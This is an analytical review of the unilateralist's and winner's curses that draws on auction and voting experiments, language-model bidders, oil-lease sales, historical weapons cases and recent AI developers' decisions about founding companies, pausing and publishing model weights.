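Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared several experiments by the average distance between people's bids and the theoretically correct bid, as a percentage of the average correct bid. In auctions where the highest bidder pays its own bid, the distance was about 25% when each bidder knew what the item was worth to them, and about 48% when the item had a common value that nobody knew. When the winner paid only the second-highest bid, the figures were about 6% and 18%. The exact sizes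 are uncertain because individual bids from the old experiments are rarely available, so Shah and colleagues estimated the figures from published summaries. But in both kinds of auction, the errors were much larger when winning gave the bidder information about the item.

Bidders may make large errors because they ignore this information or because some of them enjoy winning. A game about buying a company separates the two explanations. Only the seller knows the company's present value, and the company would be worth one and a half times as much to the buyer. The seller accepts any bid at or above the present value. Holt and Sherman (1994) ran this game with a simulated seller, and *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares their results with several theories.

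In one version, the present value was equally likely to be anything from 1.50 to 6.00. A naive buyer takes the average, 3.75, and expects the company to be worth 5.63 after the purchase. On that assumption, the best bid is 3.56, for an expected profit of 2.06 if the seller accepts. But the seller accepts only if the present value is 3.56 or less, so the companies the buyer gets are worth 3.80 to it on average, and its average profit is only 0.23. The best bid is 3.00, but participants bid even more than the naive 3.56.

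In a second version, the company's present value lay between 0.50 and 1.00. The best bid was 1.00, because owners of more valuable companies accept only higher bids. The naive bid was 0.81, and participants bid even less. In a third version, the best and naive bids were both 2.00, and participants bid roughly that amount. People who simply enjoyed winning would have bid too much in all three versions. The results are consistent with participants failing to consider what the seller's acceptance implies about the company's value.

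The same failure could therefore cause errors in either direction. A developer will deploy too often if it ignores what its rivals' refusals to deploy imply, and it will refuse to join a pause too often if it ignores what their willingness to join implies.

Another game shows roughly how much of the correction people make. Two bidders each privately learn an amount between 1 and 4, then bid for the sum of the two amounts. The winner pays the loser's bid. In equilibrium, each bids twice their own amount, because a bidder who barely wins must be facing a rival with about the same amount. A naive bidder adds 2.5, the rival's average amount, to their own. According to *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021), Avery and Kagel (1997) found that people's bids were close to 2.64 plus 1.13 times their own amount, which is much nearer the naive rule.

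A bidder with 2 would thus bid about 4.90 instead of 4. If the rival had 1.50, the bidder would win and pay about 4.34 for a prize worth 3.50. Eyster and Rabin (2005) fitted a model to these bids in which 0 means a bidder draws the full inference from winning and 1 means the bidder draws none. Their estimate was between 0.59 and 0.67, so people drew a little over a third of the inference.

As a rough illustration, suppose five developers moved a little over a third of the way from the naive rule to the best threshold for acting alone, so that they acted on estimates above 0.42 instead of 1.13. The chance that at least one of them took an act worth −1 would be about 33%, compared with 58% under the naive rule and 8% at the best threshold.

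### Language models as bidders

Shah and colleagues gathered the human results mainly to compare them with the bids of five language models. In their common-value auctions, the item was worth between 20 and 29, and each of three bidders saw a signal that could be up to 20 too high or too low. The highest of the three signals is 10 too high on average, so a bidder that trusted its signal and won would usually overpay. All the bidders in an auction ran on the same model, could bid only once, and were instructed to maximise expected profit.

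When the winner paid its own bid, four of the models bid 54% to 60% away from the correct amount on average, compared with about 48% for people. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, was 30% away. In sealed-bid auctions with known private values, it was at most 1.4% away, so it could apparently apply the rules of bidding correctly but had trouble allowing for what winning implies.

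That evidence is thin, because GPT-5-mini made only 30 bids in each kind of common-value auction. None of the five models is newer than August 2025, and current ones may do better. Still, the result is a reason for caution if developers consult AI systems about a drastic act, because a system can be excellent at ordinary calculations and fail at the inference needed to avoid the curse.

### Voting as if your vote decides

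Jurors who must be unanimous to convict face the same problem as bidders. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey found that many jurors voted roughly as theory predicts. This is the most encouraging result for a developer that has to reason alone, although people may sometimes vote this way without having reasoned as the theory describes.

*Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports a voting experiment that tested more directly whether people infer anything from the possibility that their vote decides the result. Between 50% and 80% of participants behaved suboptimally, depending on the feedback they received. Esponda and Vespa attribute these mistakes to the difficulty of extracting information from hypothetical events.

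Work on beliefs supports this explanation. A person should reach the same belief after seeing evidence as when asked beforehand what they would believe if they saw it. *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) reports an experiment on how people depart from this standard. A later version of the paper attributes part of the departure to people treating hypothetical evidence as less informative.

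If this also holds for developers, one that only imagines four rivals declining will probably be less cautious than one that has seen them decline. The order of decisions may matter for the same reason. Dekel and Piccione (2000) showed that the theory's odd predictions about unanimous juries also hold when jurors vote one after another. But *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports paired experiments in which people behaved significantly differently when they voted in turn instead of all at once. A developer deciding last could see the others' choices instead of having to imagine them, provided the others disclosed both their decisions and that they had been able to act.

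### When any one person can act

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested the unilateralist's curse itself in *It Only Takes One*, which reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with 847 more. Some were scenario studies with elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others were economic games with members of the public. In every case, everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. One real example they give is the team that synthesised the horsepox virus and published its genome, when other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon.

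Lewis and colleagues found two tendencies that partly offset each other. People often imposed an event when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, and sometimes declined to impose an event that looked desirable. The first tendency usually dominated, so events happened too often, except when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. In those cases, fear of responsibility reduced the excess.

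Kunal Baldava (2025) describes the rules of one of the games in a simulation written for a course. One of two boxes, A or B, contains a prize of one cent or one dollar, with equal odds. Each player gets a private hint that points to one box and knows how likely that hint is to be right, from 51% to 100%. The group opens box A unless at least one player imposes box B, so players have to decide how reliable a hint for B must be before they act on it.

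The best common cut-off rises quickly with group size, from about 74% with three players to about 93% with twenty, because every player who holds back is weak evidence for A. Baldava approximates the players' actual cut-offs from the data of Lewis and colleagues. These average about 76% for a one-cent prize and 80% for a one-dollar prize, and increase by less than half a percentage point when the group grows from three to twenty.

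The table shows how often at least one player would wrongly impose box B when box A holds the prize, under the best cut-off and under Baldava's approximations, which also allow for differences between players. The figures are calculated from those approximations, not observed in the experiment.

| Players | Best cut-off | Wrongly imposed at the best cut-off | Wrongly imposed, one-cent prize | Wrongly imposed, one-dollar prize |
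|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 19% | 21% | 16% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% | 32% | 25% |
| 20 | 93% | 9% | 78% | 67% |

Groups of three do about as well as theory recommends, and with a dollar at stake they are slightly too cautious. Larger groups do badly because players hardly adjust to the number of others who could act. Differences in caution make this worse. With a one-cent prize, groups of five wrongly impose box B in about 32% of the rounds where box A holds the prize, but would do so in about 26% if every player used the average cut-off. The extra errors come from players with unusually low cut-offs, so whoever acts alone tends to be less careful than the others as well as more optimistic.

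Lewis and colleagues found the most restraint when there were few actors and they knew the stakes were high, which is also true of the organisations that can build the most powerful AI systems. Ordinary caution may therefore protect against an AI developer's mistake better than the formula for naive actors suggests. However, this protection depends on the developer feeling more responsible for a disaster it causes than for one it fails to prevent. The fifth developer in the opening case thinks that catastrophe is likely if it does nothing, so it may feel more responsible for failing to act. Blame is also a weaker deterrent when the feared outcome would leave nobody to blame the developer.

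The box game cannot show how much pessimism about the default contributes to the mistake. Evidence for box B is also evidence against box A, so a player cannot be wrong about one and right about the other. A better test would give players separate hints about what happens if they act and if they don't, and vary the reliability of each.

A developer might also decide through a board or a team. In experiments reported in *Groups are more Libertarian than Individuals* (Doerrenberg, Feldhaus and colleagues, 2023), participants decided whether to intervene in other people's choices. Groups left others more freedom than individuals did in two settings, including one where the researchers had expected groups to intervene more. Even people who intervened when deciding alone were reluctant to propose an intervention to a group.

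A board might therefore reject a pivotal act that a founder would have ordered, because such an act restricts what everyone else can do. But the same reluctance could stop a group of developers from restraining another developer that was about to deploy. These results are only suggestive, since interfering with another participant's options in a laboratory is very different from either decision.

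### When people want different outcomes

The experiment closest to a drastic act in its physical consequences concerns solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight. For *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues recruited 144 undergraduates at Bologna University. The students worked in teams of two that had to agree on every choice. The instructions described the task as "production" and never mentioned the climate.

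Each team received 150 units of experimental money per round and could buy up to 15 units of cooling at 4 each. The total cooling bought applied to every team, but teams had different ideal totals of 2, 6 or 10, and each lost 10 for every unit the total was above or below its ideal. The teams played in pairs for ten rounds, then in groups of six for fifteen, with two teams with each ideal in every group. Every team knew these rules and the other teams' ideals.

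A team that wants 10 units of cooling gains from buying more until the total reaches 10, because each unit costs 4 and saves it 10. Theory therefore predicts a total of 10. But every unit above 6 costs each of the four teams that want less cooling 10, so the group as a whole earns the most with a total of 6. The groups of six averaged 9.8 units and earned 82% of the best possible amount. The teams that wanted the most cooling provided 86% of it.

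Weitzman, who proposed the idea in 2015, called this "free-driving". Whoever wants the most of something sets the level for everybody, just as the actor with the most favourable estimate decides under the unilateralist's curse. The cause is different, though, because nobody in this experiment was uncertain about the effect of cooling, and a team that wanted 10 units made no error of judgement. The teams would have learned nothing new by exchanging all their information, and a prudent team reasoning about being decisive would still have bought the cooling. The experiment therefore shows what happens when developers differ in their values, but not how often people act on a mistaken forecast.

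In a second version, teams could also pay to undo cooling. Group totals then averaged 5.97, almost exactly the best level, but the groups did much worse.

| Groups of six | Cooling only | Cooling and undoing |
|---|---|---|
| Average total cooling | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| Earnings as a share of the best possible | 82% | 34% |
| Earnings that theory predicted | 87% | 67% |
| Average earnings of teams wanting 2 units | 70 | 33 |
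| Average earnings of teams wanting 6 units | 109 | 67 |
| Average earnings of teams wanting 10 units | 115 | 23 |

Abatayo and colleagues had expected teams to lose some earnings by spending money to cancel each other's efforts. This spending was lower than predicted and cost 22% of the best possible earnings. Another 44% was lost because the total swung widely from round to round, as teams guessed at each other's responses and most guessed badly. The total was zero or less in about 23% of cases, 15 or more in about 16%, and exactly 6 in only 4.4%.

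Being able to reverse an act usually limits the damage from a mistake, but in this experiment it reduced everyone's earnings, including those of the teams that had suffered most from the cooling, because any team could reverse the others' choices without their agreement. A rival's power to counter a developer's deployment would therefore not replace a joint decision, at least if the rivals could not talk to each other. The teams in the experiment could not, and Abatayo and colleagues expect that communication would improve the results.

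*Governing Climate Geoengineering*, by Ghidoni, Abatayo and colleagues, reports a further experiment on the same game in which teams could make side payments, so that those who wanted less cooling could pay the others to hold back. In theory this should restore efficiency, but it had only a modest effect, especially with more than two teams. AI developers that tried to buy each other's restraint would also have to check that the other side had kept its promise.

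### Small stakes, known odds and practice

The players in these experiments usually knew much more about their situation than an AI developer would. In Baldava's version of the box game, players are told exactly how reliable their hint is, and the best cut-off depends on the size of the group. A developer may not know how many rivals could act, and nobody can tell it how reliable its own judgement of an untested system is. People who barely adjust to a known group size are unlikely to adjust well to one they have to guess.

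The stakes were also tiny. A team that wanted 2 units of cooling and got 10 lost about 40 euro cents in a round. In the first version of the company game, a buyer who makes the naive bid gives up only about a seventh of the profit from the best bid, and so has little reason to think harder. Higher stakes seem to make people more careful. In Baldava's approximation, raising the prize from a cent to a dollar raises the average cut-off by 4.4 percentage points. But with twenty players the best cut-off is still 13 points higher, and careful people can still fail to see what a rival's refusal implies. Firms that bid large sums of their own money are a better test of whether high stakes remove the error.

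Practice may matter more than the stakes. In Esponda and Vespa's experiment, 50% to 80% of people made the mistake, depending partly on the feedback they got. In the geoengineering experiment, losses from large swings in the total shrank as the teams gained experience, though they had not disappeared after fifteen rounds. Language models may not benefit from practice. Shah and colleagues found no meaningful learning when the models bid in repeated sealed-bid auctions and saw earlier results.

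A developer considering a pivotal act would have no earlier rounds to learn from, and might have no later ones if the act failed. The closest laboratory comparison is therefore with people's first attempts, before they have learned from feedback. In the geoengineering experiment, the swings did the most damage in those early rounds.

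## Auctions and historical cases

Oil companies that bid for drilling rights have years of practice and large sums of their own money at stake, unlike the laboratory participants. Since 1954 the United States government has sold leases on tracts of seabed by sealed bid, and the highest bidder pays its bid. A tract holds the same amount of oil whoever wins it, but each company has to estimate that amount from its own reading of seismic surveys.

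The term "winner's curse" comes from oil lease auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, argued that companies had been overpaying for leases in the Gulf of Mexico. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) quotes their conclusion that since 1950 the Gulf had "paid off at something less than the local credit union". They also showed how widely estimates differed, with the highest serious bid for a tract commonly five to ten times the lowest. In a 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

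Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen (1983) later calculated the returns on 1,223 Gulf leases from 1954 to 1969. Thaler reports that 62% of the leases were dry, 16% had some production but lost money, and only 22% made a profit. The average lease lost about $192,000, even though oil rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which no bidder could have expected.

Low returns do not prove that companies fell for the winner's curse. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, mentions a simpler possibility, that companies complained of overpaying to encourage their rivals to bid less. The returns also depend on the assumptions used to calculate them. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987) studied the same sales with a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, and found that firms made a profit overall.

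They still found that 12 of 18 firms would have earned more by lowering all their bids, and that tracts with seven or more bidders lost money on average. Their preferred explanation for the losses was that firms were uncertain how many rivals would bid. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids, so a firm could adjust its bid correctly for the competition it expected and still overpay when more rivals turned up. A developer that underestimates how many others could act would make the same mistake.

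### How bidders learned

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) ran a more direct test in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*. They compared the bids on 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana with what the tracts produced up to 1991. The tracts were sold between 1954 and 1970 in areas where nobody had drilled. In 1982 dollars, the average tract was worth $10.5 million after drilling costs and royalties. The average winning bid was $6.2 million, which left $4.3 million to cover surveys and profit.

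One measure of the winner's curse is the difference in average value between all the tracts on which firms bid a given amount and the tracts they won at that amount. The tracts won were worth $6.1 million less on average where more than six of the twelve most active firms were potential bidders, and $2.7 million less where six or fewer were. Most of the large firms allowed for this. On the more contested tracts, they bid about a third of the average value of the tracts they won. A model in which firms ignored the curse did not fit the bids.

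Firms overbid on the less contested tracts, where they seem to have overestimated the oil. Texaco did worse than the others because the tracts it bid on were worth less on average than its bids, even before allowing for the winner's curse. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau had already calculated that Texaco would have earned the most by cutting its bids to 15% of their actual size. Texaco lost only its own money. If each of the twelve firms had been able to take a drastic action alone, one firm with Texaco's judgement could have harmed everybody, however careful the other eleven were.

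These sales took place before the engineers published their article, so most firms managed without the theory. The way the sales worked probably helped, because the government announced every bid and every bidder's name after each one, and a winner saw immediately how far it had outbid the rest. The winner then had five years to drill, and the wells showed what the tract was worth. Firms could also survive a mistake. AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* reports that Arco gave its engineers the problem after a sale in which it won everything it bid on and strained its budget for a couple of years. Capen later told AAPG Explorer that the bidding model's reasonable forecasts of how many leases Arco would win and how much it would spend were the proof of the model.

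*Uncertainty, Experience and the “Winner's Curse” in OCS Lease Bidding* found that firms facing great uncertainty bid less when more rivals were bidding, as they might if they were allowing for the winner's curse. It did not find this pattern in a sale where firms had bid in the area before and some already owned neighbouring tracts.

But feedback alone may not be enough. Thaler describes an experiment in which 69 business students played a version of the company-buying game where every positive bid loses money on average. They saw the result after each of 20 rounds, and only five learned to bid a dollar or less. Experience in one setting also may not carry over to another. Dyer, Kagel and Levin tested managers from construction firms, who regularly bid for contracts, and found that they did no better than students. Dyer and colleagues think the managers had learned rules of thumb for their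 own trade without learning the reason behind them. A developer's experience with ordinary product launches might likewise be little help with a pivotal act.

### One party acts while others hold back

In several historical cases, one party acted alone and may have regretted it. The unilateralist's curse can explain such a case only if the act did harm and others who could have done the same had considered it and judged it harmful.

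Australia's rabbits are the clearest example of the harm. Bostrom and colleagues report that the country had virtually no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm and would offer a touch of home and some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

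But nothing in this account suggests that other landowners had considered importing rabbits and decided against it. They may never have thought of it, in which case Austin could have learned nothing from their inaction. He also had a private reason to go ahead, since he wanted to hunt. He misjudged the effects of releasing rabbits rather than the effects of doing nothing, because he did not think he was saving Australia from anything.

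The publication of the hydrogen bomb's mechanism fits the pattern better. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it in 1979. They accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the weapon, but they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by letting a small security elite make nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Their case for publishing therefore depended partly on a pessimistic view of what would happen if nobody did.

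Four governments had held back, but governments have their own reasons to keep a powerful weapon to themselves, so their refusals are weak evidence about whether publishing served the common good. Other outsiders could perhaps have worked out the mechanism too, and nobody knows how many did and kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

The horsepox case is hard to judge for similar reasons. A team built the virus from synthetic DNA and published an account of how it did so, though other researchers might have held back for fear of helping someone make a weapon. In the title of an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether this was "a case of the unilateralist's curse." The EA Forum's reading list on the curse recommends the article for connecting it to other factors.

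One such factor could be the credit scientists get for being first, which Bostrom and colleagues mention as a general incentive. A team can want that credit and also sincerely believe its work is useful. The synthesis would count as a case of the curse only if other teams could have done the same work and had decided against it. The outcome does not settle the matter yet, because any harm would be rare and might come decades later.

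### Fear of a rival that was not racing

In two of the best-known twentieth-century cases, people were mistaken about a rival. Belfield (2022) describes both in *Are you really in a race?*, relying mainly on Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine*.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and told almost nobody for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt urging an atomic programme, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom and Szilard feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Rotblat spoke to his colleagues in Britain out of the same fear.

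Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942. Its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and the materials and labour were needed for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, also could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere. These doubts about safety helped to restrain Germany, which Allied scientists had feared would be reckless.

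Belfield estimates that the American project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. At its peak the project cost 0.4% of the country's GDP, which he thinks would have been hard to justify without the war and the scientists' advocacy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war, helped by extensive espionage on the American project.

Szilard and Rotblat may have been outliers in 1939, when other physicists who had seen the danger were possibly keeping quiet. But neither could build a bomb alone. The American programme needed Roosevelt's approval, which he gave in October 1941, and the work of many scientists who shared the fear of a German bomb. Those scientists would probably have voted for the project. Since the whole group made the same error, deferring to the group could not have corrected it, but reliable information about Germany could have.

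Even that information changed little when it came. Rotblat learned from a British colleague in the autumn of 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and he resigned. By Ellsberg's account he was the only scientist to do so, and a threat of deportation kept him from telling the others why. By then Rotblat's minority judgement was correct, and a reader replying to Belfield says the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information.

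Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. Suppose that the project did one unit of harm and was certain to prevent a German monopoly that would have done ten. The project would then have been justified if the chance of a German bomb was above 10%. By late 1944 the chance was close to zero, yet the project continued, so the decision to continue is easier to criticise than the decision to start.

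Experts disagreed about the "missile gap" from the start. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, an official American study, the Gaither Report, warned that the United States was falling behind. By the summer of 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959. The Army and the Navy dissented, but the government sidelined their views. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that he was turning out missiles "like sausages", but a new estimate in 1961 found four Soviet missiles at a single site, against about forty American ones.

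Here the gloomiest forecast prevailed over milder ones, much as in the unilateralist's curse, but the cause was different because a single government chose which forecast to believe. Incentives may also have played a part. Belfield suggests that the military and its suppliers gain funding by exaggerating threats, and it remains unclear whether John F. Kennedy believed in the missile gap or just used it to attack his opponents. Secrecy also helped the error persist, because officials classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret. As with the bomb, the American programme did not slow when the truth emerged.

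Belfield adds two shorter examples of the same mistake.

| What one side feared | What was true | What the fearful side did |
|---|---|---|
| A German atomic bomb | Germany had decided against a full programme in 1942 | Built the bomb by 1945 |
| Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, 1954–1957 | There were 30 of the feared type in 1956, and they could not reach the continental United States | Built up a fleet of over 2,500 bombers |
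| Hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961 | There were four in 1961 | Rushed to develop and stockpile its own |
| American cheating on the 1972 treaty against biological weapons | The United States had ended its programme | The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history |

In all four cases, people misjudged what would happen if they held back. Most of those who pushed for these weapons knew how dangerous they were, and some opposed them before or afterwards. Belfield worries that fear of a Chinese project could draw careful AI researchers into a similar sprint. He recommends first checking whether the rival is really racing, for example by tracking its computing power and spending, and whether its leading researchers have stopped publishing.

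### The case for mavericks

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main historical objection to their own principle of conformity. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them, so the world might be worse off if everyone had always followed the principle.

*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* supports this objection with historical examples. On a strict reading of the principle, Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The paper also cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom; and Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false.

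Several of these examples do not test the principle, because it applies only when everyone is acting for the common good. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's aims, and a reader of the essay makes a similar point about Galileo and the Church. Semmelweis is a better test, since other doctors presumably wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing on one ward and stop if it failed, which is not possible with a pivotal act. Petrov's case even supports caution, because his lone judgement made a drastic response less likely.

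Among other replies to the objection, Bostrom and colleagues also suggest here that successful mavericks are easier to remember, particularly if the successes were rarer but more extreme than the failures. Their other main reply is that the curse could be harmful and still have done good in the past. If scholars were once far too deferential to authority, a bias towards acting alone would, by luck, have offset that deference and brought them closer to the right amount of independence.

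On this view, the right amount of extra caution depends on how much pressure to conform already exists. In the model with five actors, the best threshold for acting alone is 1.13. If social pressure already keeps people from acting on any estimate below 1.13, and they raise their threshold by another 1.13 to correct for the curse, they correct twice for the same bias. The group would then miss a good act worth +1 about 58% of the time, instead of 5%.

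Bostrom and colleagues think the pressure to conform has weakened, at least in science, where independence has become a virtue and researchers win prizes for originality. *The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* disagrees, citing loyalty to friends and factions, lawsuits, lost funding and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. It also claims that in dangerous areas such as weapons technology, people understand the harms well enough that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. Rotblat and the staff of the *Progressive* are evidence against that claim, since they meant well and released information about weapons.

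Readers of the essay also disagree about whether the past is a guide. One argues that acting alone has been good "until it suddenly isn't", because new inventions could end human history rather than just arrive a little sooner. Another replies that every age could have said the same. This is a fair warning against assuming the present is special, but it does not show that irreversible acts are as safe as reversible ones.

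### Where institutions contain the curse

Armstrong instead argues that acting alone has often turned out well because societies have built institutions that tolerate individual mistakes and even make use of them. Most new businesses are probably bad ideas, so the curse is a sensible warning to each founder, but society still gains from letting many try because the market weeds out the failures. Courts, politics and universities likewise set biased people against each other and often reach reasonable results.

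He connects this with Edmund Burke's view that traditions hold collective wisdom about how to avoid past dangers. Institutions adapt after something has gone wrong, so he makes exceptions for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Governments in the 1920s had no effective way to control pollution, so nothing corrected the error when companies added lead to petrol, and the designer should have been far more careful. He also expects regulators to struggle when a large technology company gives a popular but harmful product to many people at once. A small company needs to worry less, because regulators can more easily deal with its product afterwards.

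In his view, future AI is all three, though he expressly excluded the AI of 2016, when he was writing. Oil companies and Armstrong's institutions learned from mistakes they survived and could examine, but a failed pivotal act might not allow such learning.

Armstrong may still be too confident about established institutions. The mistaken belief in a missile gap arose inside a government with several intelligence agencies whose job was to get such estimates right. Some of them dissented, but the government ignored their disagreement instead of using it to correct the error.

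### Refusals that nobody recorded

Case histories are a poor way to measure the curse because decisions not to act usually leave no record. Rotblat correctly assumed that other physicists were doing the same experiments, and some of them may also have vowed to keep quiet. If they never mentioned the vow, historians cannot count them.

The number of people who could have acted matters a great deal, and it is missing from the record. In the basic model, a lone actor takes an act worth −1 about 16% of the time, while at least one member of a group of twenty does so 97% of the time. In both cases the historical record would show one person making one mistake, so nobody could tell from it whether that person had bad judgement or was the most optimistic of twenty sensible people.

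Good acts that nobody took are also missing from the historical record. If a scientist deferred to colleagues and suppressed a discovery that would have saved lives, no list of disasters includes the loss. The record therefore omits some of the harm caused by conformity as well as some of the restraint that prevented harm, and it does not show which omission is larger.

The choice of cases adds another bias. Belfield acknowledges in reply to a reader that he could be criticised for choosing cases because they ended in a mistaken race. Countries have also underestimated their rivals, as when the Americans estimated that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield meant his two stories as a warning that mistaken races happen, and says someone should study whether overestimating or underestimating a rival is more common.

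Offshore leases avoid much of this problem because the government published the losing bids as well as the winning ones. Hendricks and colleagues could therefore see how many firms had valued a tract less than the winner, and later what the tract was worth. But they could not see which firms had studied a tract closely and decided not to bid.

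## What AI developers have done, and why

As far as anyone knows, no AI developer has attempted a pivotal act. But developers have made smaller decisions with a similar structure, such as founding a new company, loosening a safety rule or publishing a model's weights. In each case, one company could go ahead whatever the others thought, and everyone had to live with the result. In 2026, two developers also each held back on their own.

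### Companies founded out of distrust

Elon Musk and Sam Altman founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because Musk feared what others would do with powerful AI. Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, quotes a press account of a conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind. Musk said people needed to colonise Mars as a refuge in case AI turned on them. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them there. Hoffman presents this as the moment Musk decided he had to act.

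Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, gives a more specific reason. He writes that Musk feared Google's leaders having power over AGI, particularly after statements suggesting that they would accept an AI that led to human extinction. He does not quote the statements or say who made them.

Similar fears have accompanied later companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had left OpenAI, launched xAI in 2023. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025), which sets out the saviour premium model, summarises how the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI justify taking part in the race. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to have the most leverage over the industry's safety standards. Musk presented xAI as a corrective to OpenAI's and Google's systems. Altman has argued that AGI led by a democratic United States is the only hedge against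 authoritarian alternatives.

Tan reads all three justifications as claims to be better at safety than others. This fits Amodei's argument fairly well, but Altman's is mainly about who should hold power, which is a difference of values. All three justifications were also made in public by people who need investors and staff, so they are weak evidence of private motives.

Founding a company is less drastic than deploying an untested system, but anyone with enough money can do it, and it is hard to undo. It also adds another developer that could take a drastic step, which raises the chance that somebody takes a harmful one. A careful founder therefore has to make the other companies safer by enough to offset this added risk. In his argument about leverage, Amodei effectively claims that Anthropic does this.

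### A pause that depends on the lead

In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the revised policy, under which the company will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic's willingness to pause therefore depends on both how dangerous its model is and how close its competitors are.

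A company can reasonably argue for going ahead if a rival is about to build an equally dangerous system, because pausing alone would do little to protect anybody. But to justify going ahead, the company must also believe that its own system is safer, that being ahead lets it do some other good, or that it would suffer from falling behind.

The condition also limits how long a pause can last. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of rivals that keep working at full speed, and it regards six months as a significant lead. It can pause for three months before its lead falls below that threshold. If the safety problem takes a year to solve, the company resumes work with the problem unsolved.

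If every developer adopted the same rule, it would bind at most one of them at a time, and none in a close race. All five developers in the opening case could think their systems too dangerous to deploy and still continue, because none had a significant lead. If the company's rivals also stopped, however, its lead would no longer shrink and it could go on pausing.

The rule depends on the company's own belief about its lead, so it allows the kind of error behind the missile gap. If the company leads by nine months but believes it leads by five, it will not pause at all. The companies most worried about their rivals will be the quickest to conclude that their lead is too small to pause.

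Axios also reports a case in which one company's refusal achieved little. Anthropic would not let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI, which says it has many of the same worries about safety, announced that it would supply its own models for use on classified networks. According to critics, the terms still allow a wide range of military uses, and even the surveillance of Americans.

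One willing supplier was enough for the department, just as one favourable estimate is enough under the unilateralist's curse. But OpenAI may have wanted the contract, trusted the terms it had negotiated or held a different view of military work, so the deal does not show that it misjudged anything. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He thinks the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic's restraint did bring some commercial reward, as its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after the dispute.

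### Publishing the weights

Publishing a system's weights fits the formal model of the curse more closely. If five companies have comparable systems and one publishes its weights, everyone has access to that level of capability, even if the other four keep theirs private.

Musk originally wanted OpenAI to spread AI widely. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account in which the founders concluded that many competing systems would be safer because they would check each other, much as people work together to stop criminals. Musk told *Wired* that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Greenspun later asked a friend at OpenAI whether he could download the source code, and the friend laughed.

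OpenAI could change its mind about publishing because it had withheld the weights of its later systems. Nobody can recall published weights, so even if companies switched from publishing to withholding as often as the reverse, the stock of published systems would only grow.

The first release at a given level of capability matters most. Suppose it is worth −1 in the basic model, so that each naive company has a 15.9% chance of publishing. After one company publishes, a second release of a similar model adds little harm, perhaps −0.1, and each remaining company has a 46% chance of publishing. So even if most companies end up publishing their weights, most of them may have thought the first release was unwise.

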